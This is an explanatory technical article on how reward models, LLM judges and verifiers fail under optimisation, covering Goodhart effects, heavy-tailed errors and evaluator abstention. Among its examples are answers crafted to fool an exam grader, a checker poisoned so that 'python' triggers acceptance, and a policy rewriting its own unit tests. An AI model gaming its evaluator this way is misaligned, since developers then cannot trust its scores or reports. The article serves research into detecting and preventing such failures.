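# How evaluators fail on unfamiliar inputs under optimisation, and abstention as a defence

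## Evaluators, optimisation and abstention

After a language model's initial training, developers improve it largely by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes more scores than people can provide, so an automatic evaluator provides most of them. An evaluator is any model or procedure whose scores developers use to train another model, called the policy, or to select its outputs. Developers know an evaluator's error rate only for the kinds of input on which they trained or checked it. Optimisation pushes the policy towards high-scoring outputs, including some that the evaluator scores highly by mistake. One possible defence is abstention, in which the evaluator explicitly refuses to score an input.

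### Three kinds of evaluator

A reward model is a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. To build one, developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which they prefer. They then fit the model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability of preference. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a formula equivalent to

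$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right]\right)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score. Training adjusts the model to raise the average logarithm of this probability over all the recorded comparisons. Equal scores imply an even chance that an annotator prefers either response, a gap of one point implies 73%, and a gap of three points 95%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself. For that reason Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scale until the starting policy averaged zero. The comparisons are themselves noisy: Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. And since the final layer converts any text into a number, a reward model returns a score for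 gibberish just as it does for an ordinary answer.

An LLM judge needs no preference data of its own. Developers give a general-purpose language model an instruction, a question and an output, and ask it for a grade or a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for example, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad prompted judges to return True or False, with a brief explanation, for answers to factual questions. Without a reference answer, such a judge depends on what the model learned in training. When the model lacks the relevant knowledge or hallucinates, nothing in the verdict shows that it is unreliable.

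A verifier compares an output with a reference, such as an answer key or a set of tests. In mathematics, the usual reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 if it is not. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes programs that match answers, programs that run the output (as when code has to pass unit tests), and language models that judge the output against the reference. These language models differ from ordinary LLM judges only in having the reference. A program is usually the better choice where it can do the checking because, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out, it returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run. Open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way, so reward models and judges remain in use.

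Verifiers still make mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compares a rule-based verifier with an LLM verifier on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625. The LLM verifier rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Those 168 are 33.6% of all 500 problems, so it accepted more than 33.6% of the wrong answers.

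### Two ways of optimising

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, that is, stronger selection for a high score. Researchers measure how far this moves the outputs with the KL divergence, which compares two distributions. For each output it takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability now and its probability at the start, and it averages this over the outputs as they now are. For best-of-n the standard formula is

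$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The distance therefore grows slowly. It is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when choosing the best of 16, and about 10 when choosing the best of 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the better-scored ones more probable; then the cycle repeats with the changed policy. A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in DeepSeek's own run, and compares each output's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

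$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the output's advantage. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If every output in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

If a verifier accepts four answers out of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1 and each rejected one −1. If it accepts only one, that answer's advantage is +2.65, and each of the others has −0.38. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the accepted answer is correct, so on a hard question that the policy otherwise fails, a single mistaken acceptance pushes the policy unusually strongly towards a wrong answer. Some later variants drop the division by the standard deviation because, as *Reinforcement Learning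 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. But every version that compares an output with its group's average needs a number for each output, so if an evaluator returns no score, the developer has to decide how to handle that output.

Many training runs add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm, the charge comes off the reward:

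$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and the coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. At $\beta=0.1$, an output that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference model did loses 0.23 from its reward. The original GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss instead, so the advantages don't change. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty in PPO is meant to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for training models to solve mathematics problems with tools, omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

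### An exam grader outside its range

*ACTA* (Suen, Yaneva and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name that the National Board of Medical Examiners, an American examining body, built to grade short written answers. A question describes a patient and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. The system converts a new answer into a list of numbers, finds the most similar answer among those that clinicians have already marked for the same question, and copies its mark. ACTA serves as a judge, although it matches answers rather than prompting a language model, and nearly every term needed here applies to it.

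The mark that ACTA gives is a proxy score. The gold score is the better measure of quality that it stands in for, here the mark the clinicians would have given. In machine-learning experiments, the gold score often comes from an answer key or from a stronger model that takes no part in training. Gao and colleagues found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels.

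ACTA's marks closely follow the clinicians' on ordinary answers. In *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained ACTA on about 70% of 36,735 real responses to 71 exam questions and tested it on the rest. It reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of .98 out of 1. They then simulated what students who did not know the answer might write to win credit. ACTA marked as correct 6.1% of the answers made of words sampled from the patient's description and 18.9% of those that summarised the case. The exam's guidelines treat an answer as incorrect if it lists plausible wrong diagnoses alongside the right one, but ACTA marked 43.5% of such answers as correct.

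Each of these is a false acceptance, a bad output that the evaluator scores as good. The simulated answers are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they are unlike those on which the examiners trained and checked the grader. The F1 of .98 was a sound measurement of ACTA on real exam scripts, but it did not predict the 43.5%. Hong and colleagues distinguish prompts that are new to a reward model from responses whose source is new to it. In this test, the exam questions stayed the same and only the source of the answers changed. Reinforcement learning also changes the source of the responses, even when the prompts stay the same, because training keeps changing the policy that writes them.

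Unlike a student, who has to think of a trick before using it, a policy can find one by chance. When it produces an output that the evaluator wrongly accepts, the update makes similar outputs more likely, so the next round contains more of them. If this continues long enough, it leads to overoptimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls.

ACTA can also abstain. If the closest marked answer falls below a similarity threshold, the system gives no mark and flags the answer for a human rater, which is generally called escalation. Coverage is the share of inputs that the evaluator scores, and selective risk is the error rate among those. Suen and colleagues measured the trade-off between the two on a test set of about 2,500 answers. With a fifth of the data for training and a threshold of .95, ACTA left 734 answers unscored, a coverage of about 71%, and its F1 on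 the rest was .991. Lowering the threshold to .65 raised coverage to almost 100% and reduced F1 to .95.

Those answers were all ordinary ones, and the threshold offers less protection against the simulated answers than its design suggests. ACTA assigns a mark only above its operating threshold, so the falsely accepted answers must have resembled answers that clinicians had marked correct. A list that includes the right diagnosis would naturally do so. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues plotted the responses to two of the questions. The simulated answers overlapped heavily with the correct answers for one question and lay well apart from them for the other. An answer from an unfamiliar source can still be similar to familiar answers by the grader's own measure, and abstention does not guard against this.

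### Evaluators that decline and policies that decline

Much of the literature on abstention concerns policies that answer "I don't know", rather than evaluators that decline to give a score. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to abstain on unanswerable questions. The policy receives a reward of 0.3 for saying that it does not know and a further 0.7 if it also correctly identifies what information is missing. The evaluator scores every output, including refusals. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), an LLM judge labels the policy's answer as correct, incorrect or abstention. The third label means that the policy abstained, not that the judge was unable to decide.

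In evaluator abstention, the policy gives an answer, perhaps confidently, and the evaluator declines to grade it. In Badshah and colleagues' system, a judge first assesses an answer from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and assesses the answer again, and if the uncertainty is still too high, it returns no verdict. They observe that earlier methods with comparable statistical guarantees mostly filtered the evaluated model's answers, whereas theirs controls the judge's errors.

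The two sorts of abstention can nevertheless affect each other, because a policy learns when to refuse from the scores it receives. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain. One of their judges confidently rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and never abstained during that run. The model trained on its scores learned to refuse questions about such capitals, including 98% of new ones.

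### When is no score better than a bad one?

If the judge in that experiment had declined to grade the questions about former states, the policy would not have received eleven mistaken penalties. But it would also have learned little about those questions, and someone would have had to notice that the judge was unreliable on them. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad score does, which varies greatly with the kind of error.

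Random evaluator errors sometimes do little harm to training. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, summarised in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of its questions still reached 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, against 75.9% with clean rewards. A different model, however, collapsed with 30% reversed. Errors are far more dangerous when the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment the survey covers, Egashira and colleagues altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that "python" triggered a false acceptance. The share of problems that the trained model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

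Abstention also limits training, because the policy learns nothing from an unscored output unless a person or a stronger evaluator supplies the missing score at extra cost. An evaluator that abstains on unfamiliar inputs will withhold its score from both a new trick and a correct answer in a new form, since familiarity alone cannot distinguish them. Giving unscored outputs a reward of zero does not avoid the problem. Where zero is the lowest reward, GRPO treats an unscored output exactly like a wrong answer.

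## How optimisation moves outputs away from what the evaluator has seen

How much an evaluator's mistakes matter depends on how often optimisation selects the misjudged outputs. That frequency depends on how best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning change the probability of each output.

### What each method does to the distribution

For a given prompt, rank all the starting policy's possible outputs by score, and let $u$ be the share of them that score no higher than a particular output. A single random sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale. The best of $n$ samples lands below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. With $n=16$, the very top outputs become 16 times as likely and the median output about 2,000 times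 less likely. Averaging its logarithm yields the standard formula for the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers often treat it as exact. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the $n$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long free-form answers. If a policy can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes.

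Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different effect. The policy that best balances the average score against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is again the starting policy and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula gives the direction in which the run is heading. At $\beta=0.1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Best-of-n takes account only of the ranking, and it never makes an output more than $n$ times as likely. Exponential reweighting responds to the size of the score, and it has no such ceiling unless the score itself has a limit.

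Both methods use only the score. If the score is the sum of the gold score $g$ and an error $\varepsilon$, the reweighting factor is the product of $\exp(g/\beta)$ and $\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$, so a point of overrating raises an output's probability as much as a point of real quality. Errors therefore shift probability from outputs the evaluator underrates to those it overrates. This happens even if the errors average zero over the starting policy's outputs, so an ordinary check on those outputs would find the evaluator unbiased.

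Suppose quality and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 16 outputs then has an average score of 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 512 outputs, each part averages about 2.15. In both cases selection improves quality, but only by half as much as it raises the proxy score.

### One bad output in a thousand

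Errors do more damage when they are rare and large. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but the evaluator scores it above all the ordinary outputs, which it scores correctly. Best-of-n then selects a bad output whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is bad, which has probability $1-0.999^n$. To measure the effect on quality, suppose the gold scores of ordinary outputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and bad outputs have a gold score of −2.

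| Samples (n) | KL from the formula (nats) | Chance of selecting the bad kind | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| 80 | 3.4 | 7.7% | 2.1 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% | −0.1 |

The average gold score peaks at around 80 samples, and by 1,024 it is slightly lower than with no selection. This overoptimisation happens even though the evaluator judges 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs correctly. A developer who checked the evaluator on 500 random outputs from that policy would have a 61% chance of seeing none that it misjudges.

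Exponential reweighting can reach the same point quickly. If the ordinary outputs all had the same score and $\beta$ were 0.1, the bad kind would need a score advantage of 0.69 points to make up half of the optimal policy's outputs.

The example also shows why KL divergence is a poor guide to whether the evaluator is still seeing familiar outputs. A policy that produced the bad kind 40% of the time, and otherwise behaved as it did at the start, would be 2.1 nats from its starting point. Best-of-n with 21 samples moves the same distance but selects the bad kind in about 2% of cases. A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the distribution moves, but does not determine which outputs gain probability.

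### Four Goodhart effects

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects with different causes.

The normal-distribution example is a case of the regressional effect. Selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable. It occurs even when the inputs are familiar. If an evaluator scored 16 answers much like those on which the developer had checked it, the highest-scoring answer would still tend to be one it had overrated.

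In the extremal effect, selection pushes towards cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the measure rests on a simplification that was accurate enough in the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read too low. The extremal effect requires unfamiliar inputs. The bad kind in the 1-in-1,000 example produces this effect if the developer's checks included nothing like it.

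The causal effect arises when someone acts on the measure or its causes in a way that breaks the measure's connection with the goal. A teacher who alters a pupil's marks changes the measure without teaching the pupil anything, and a coding policy that rewrote its own unit tests would do the same. The adversarial effect involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Reinforcement learning resembles one variant, in which the incentive makes the agent search for high values of the measure, and this search produces extremal effects or worsens regressional ones.

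A detector could flag an extremal error, because the input differs from those on which the developer checked the evaluator. But an answer overrated through purely regressional error looks like any other, so an evaluator that abstains only on unfamiliar inputs will still score it.

### Light and heavy tails

Regressional error does not always ruin the result. Quality kept rising in the normal-distribution example because the errors had a light tail, meaning that larger and larger errors quickly become rare. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the errors above four standard deviations also exceed five. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, one in eight errors above 1,000 also exceeds 2,000.

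When quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from fairly large values of both, because an extreme value of either alone is much less likely. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, the same score is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from unusual quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for selection above a score threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality eventually returns to its level before selection. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the selected outputs are no worse on average than the originals.

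El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, follow what happens along the way, also assuming independence in their main results. They let quality range evenly from 0 to 1 and vary the error. With exponentially distributed error, quality improves and then levels off. With a power-law error, where the density is proportional to $x^{-k}$ and $k$ is above 3, quality improves and then falls sharply back to its original average. Among the outputs that pass a high threshold $m$, those of quality $g$ have an average score of

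$$m+\frac{m-g}{k-2}$$

which is higher when quality is lower. A worse output needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and with a power law, the larger the error it needs, the further it tends to overshoot. Proxy and quality therefore become negatively correlated among the top scorers, even though they are positively correlated overall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from this case. If the overall correlation between proxy and quality is 0.99, it may be counterproductive to be more selective than the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends heavily on the distributions. When they also gave quality a power-law tail, thinner than the error's, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million, although the rule would have put the limit near one in 256. When quality had the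 heavier tail, the proxy remained an excellent guide at any level of selection.

A KL penalty does not solve the problem of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues show that if the proxy score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of outputs that score above some very high level $t$ to $c/t$, which adds at least about $c$ to the average score. Suppose the starting probability of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and the aim is to gain 10 points. With $t=1{,}000$, the new policy produces such outputs 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. With $t=100{,}000$, it produces them once in 10,000 times, and the divergence is about 0.002 nats. If the scores instead followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a gain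 of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

This result does not require independence. If quality itself has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting policy can't be much better than it, so nearly all of the extra score is error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a companion post, points out that such a policy matches the starting policy almost all the time, so someone watching its outputs might notice nothing. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely both grow in actual training, which could allow quality to improve.

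The companion post suggests either limiting the score to a range such as −1 to 1 or capping how much more likely the policy may make any output. Best-of-n already has such a cap, since it raises no output's probability more than $n$-fold. Either remedy removes the extreme gains at negligible divergence, but neither prevents optimisation from favouring errors. In the 1-in-1,000 example, optimisation still favours the bad kind of output if it gets the highest available score. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, exponential reweighting favours the top score over the bottom one by a factor of about 485 million.

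### Do real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the chat model's text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

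Random sampling gives little information about extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best ones scored only about two points above the chat model's average and were extremely improbable under that model. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points. Heavy-tailed catastrophic Goodhart therefore does not look like the main danger for these models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

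Light-tailed, independent errors should let quality keep rising under optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall when they optimised against a reward model. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavier tails than the open ones.

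An evaluator's mistakes usually depend on what the output contains, which is a good reason to doubt that its error is independent of the answer's quality. Independent error would behave like a random number added to each score, with the same spread for excellent answers and terrible ones. But a feature that causes the evaluator to overrate an answer may well make the answer worse. The evaluator may also be accurate on one kind of output and nearly useless on another, which is the situation the extremal effect describes.

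Dropping the assumption can overturn the reassuring result for light tails. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The evaluator makes normally distributed errors with variance 4 on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, and no errors on any others. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. If it made the same errors on every output, quality would grow without limit as selection became stronger. Making the evaluator perfectly accurate on the best outputs worsens the result of strong selection, because the highest scores then go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors and quality stays bounded.

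Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence in full. In one, quality and error follow a joint normal distribution, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. At a high score threshold $m$, average quality is approximately

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The proof assumes $a>b$, meaning that quality varies more than error does, which makes the fraction always positive. Otherwise it can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ it equals −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. For this to happen, errors must be large compared with the real differences in quality and must strongly favour bad outputs. A policy whose outputs have all become similarly good could plausibly meet the first requirement, because the real differences between them would be small.

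In their other case, the error has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when quality is lower. Quality then falls towards its minimum as selection increases, whereas it would only return to average if error and quality were independent. Unexpectedly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, a distribution in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has its heaviest tail where quality is lowest. Strong enough selection then makes average quality fall without limit. A developer could not detect this by measuring the error's average and variance, even separately for good and bad outputs.

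Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these results that developers cannot know in advance where optimising a general-purpose system will become harmful. The true goal has no exact mathematical statement, so nobody can determine the tail of the difference between it and the proxy. They regard harmful overoptimisation as the plausible default and argue for a principled limit on optimisation. The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so the claim about the default is a matter of judgement. The claim about prediction is harder to dismiss, because even where an answer key supplies a gold score and developers can measure errors during training, a sample of several thousand outputs would almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in a million.

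### A proxy that fails on familiar inputs

Optimisation can also lower quality when the evaluator is given no unfamiliar inputs and its errors stay fixed. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies decision problems with finitely many states and actions, in which the proxy and the true objective each assign a fixed reward to every action in every state. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space.

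A problem with one state and three actions is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for action A, 2 for action B and 0 for idling, and the proxy swaps the rewards for A and B. The policy starts by choosing each action a third of the time, which earns an average true reward of 1. The quickest way to raise the proxy reward is to replace idling with A. This also raises the true reward, which reaches 1.33 when the policy no longer idles and chooses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Then the only way to raise the proxy reward further is to replace B with A, which takes the proxy reward from 1.67 to 2 but lowers the true reward back to 1.

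Geometrically, the policy moved in the direction that most increased the proxy reward until it reached a face of the polytope, then moved along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees (here it is 60), the initial movement through the interior always increases the true reward, but movement along a face may not. Exponential reweighting follows a smoother path to the same endpoint, with the true reward at 1.15 when $\beta=1$ and returning to 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

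The proxy overrates A by one point and underrates B by one point throughout. Early on this does little harm, because either action is better than idling. Later the proxy affects only the choice between A and B, which it gets wrong. An evaluator that abstained on unfamiliar inputs would never abstain here, because the policy takes every action from the first step.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this occurs in small grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems, using proxies that blended the true reward with a second random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on their choice of problems and proxies, so it does not carry over to language models, but it shows that the effect is neither universal nor rare.

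Their remedy is to stop early. The developer supplies an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training ends once the proxy gains too little per unit of movement to guarantee that the true reward is still improving. With a limit of 60 degrees, the rule would halt the three-action example when idling runs out. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but it also stopped many runs that were still improving. The average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the problem. If the developer sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

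## How evaluators go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons but scores any text. When a text is unlike anything in those comparisons, the training data do not determine its score, which depends instead on how the model happens to extend what it learned. This cannot be detected from the score alone.

### Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant, which can differ between prompts. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. This matters when comparing raw scores across prompts or between reward models, but not in GRPO, where subtracting the group's average removes the constant.

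The loss also doesn't determine how to score responses unlike those in the comparisons. Suppose all the training answers have between 50 and 300 words, and annotators tend to prefer the longer of two. One scoring function might keep rising with length, another might level off at 300 words, and another might fall from there. If all three give the same scores up to 300 words, they have the same training loss and the same accuracy on new answers in that range. At 2,000 words their scores are very different, and a policy trained on the first would learn to write very long answers.

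Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much this freedom matters in practice. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. From each model they trained five reward models with different seeds, giving 25 per task and size. These performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. The largest (3 billion parameters) averaged 71.4% accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

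Reward models from different pretraining runs diverged once they had to select outputs. Two such models chose different best-of-16 outputs more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant replies. Some of this disagreement could be harmless, since several of the 16 outputs may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen output much lower than the model that chose it did. Models from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than those from other runs did, so they evidently shared some of the choosing model's errors. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

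### Confidence far from the data

An arbitrary score would be less dangerous if the model's confidence dropped whenever it had no relevant data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a common type of classifier, the ReLU network, does the opposite. Its units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

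Almost any input, if multiplied by larger and larger numbers, eventually enters a region it never leaves, because there are only finitely many regions. From then on, the gaps between the classes' scores change at a constant rate, and one class's lead over the others grows without limit. The classifier turns these gaps into probabilities with the same exponential formula that Bradley-Terry uses for two responses. If two classes' scores are one point apart at a certain distance from the origin and the gap grows in proportion to distance, confidence is 73% there, 99.3% at five times the distance and 99.995% at ten times, even if no training example is near the furthest point.

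Rescaling the outputs to make the classifier less confident does not solve the problem. Halving every gap only doubles the distance at which an input reaches the same confidence. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions will also miss these inputs, because the classifier is confident about them. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples. When an input is far from all the examples, each one contributes little to the scores, so the network assigns nearly equal probability to each class. ACTA, the exam grader that abstains when no marked answer is similar enough, follows a related principle.

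The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical linear parts in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, which excludes images, because their pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem does not cover language models either, because their inputs are tokens from a finite vocabulary and their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It still shows that high confidence can result from the form of the function alone, with no evidence behind it, though it does not prove that a reward model is overconfident on strange text. A reward model's final layer is linear, however, so its score doubles if an unfamiliar response produces internal values twice as large in the same direction.

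### Trends, correlates and missing defects

Sometimes an evaluator extends a real trend too far. A longer summary often covers more of the original, so annotators have good reason to prefer it to a very short one. If the score keeps rising with length beyond the range in the training data, the highest-scoring summary will be much too long. Summaries became too verbose when Eisenstein and colleagues optimised for summary quality. Optimising for factual consistency with the source made them too short, presumably because a shorter summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong.

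An evaluator can also rely on a feature that accompanied good answers in training but did not make them good. If careful answers more often had headings and numbered steps, the evaluator could reduce its training loss by rewarding that layout, which a policy can easily produce without the care. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, assistant policies trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. Unlike errors from extrapolating a trend, this kind of error does not require extreme inputs. The evaluator can overrate an answer of normal length with a normal number of headings.

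Finally, an evaluator may fail to penalise a defect that never appeared in its training comparisons. If both responses in nearly every pair address the prompt, training does little to teach the model to score off-topic responses lower. One of Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models gave an off-topic reply a positive score, and combining it with other reward models reduced the error. Combining models did not help with another reply, which was long-winded and unresponsive, because every model in the group scored it positively. Verifiers can have the same gap. For example, a program that fails only on a case the unit tests omit will still pass them.

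General training for robustness may not fill such gaps. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests whether reward models keep their rankings when the inputs are altered, tried adding a training penalty meant to make scores more stable. The penalty made the reward model more robust overall but not on the safety questions, probably because the training data contained no explicit safety cases.

Different errors also need different data to correct them. Comparisons that include very long answers would correct an extrapolated trend, and pairs in which the neatly formatted answer is wrong would reduce the evaluator's reliance on format. A defect missing from the training data is harder to correct because developers have to think of it first. A 2,000-word answer is also easier to detect as unfamiliar than a wrong answer in a familiar format.

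### New prompts and new responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at the data company Scale AI made an early measurement of these effects in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They tested an open reward model on pairs of English summaries, and made the inputs unfamiliar by machine-translating the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. They measured the model's accuracy and its calibration, meaning how closely its Bradley-Terry probabilities matched its actual success rate. To compute the calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten confidence bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

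| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompt did, and it made calibration worse. To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they damaged the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text.

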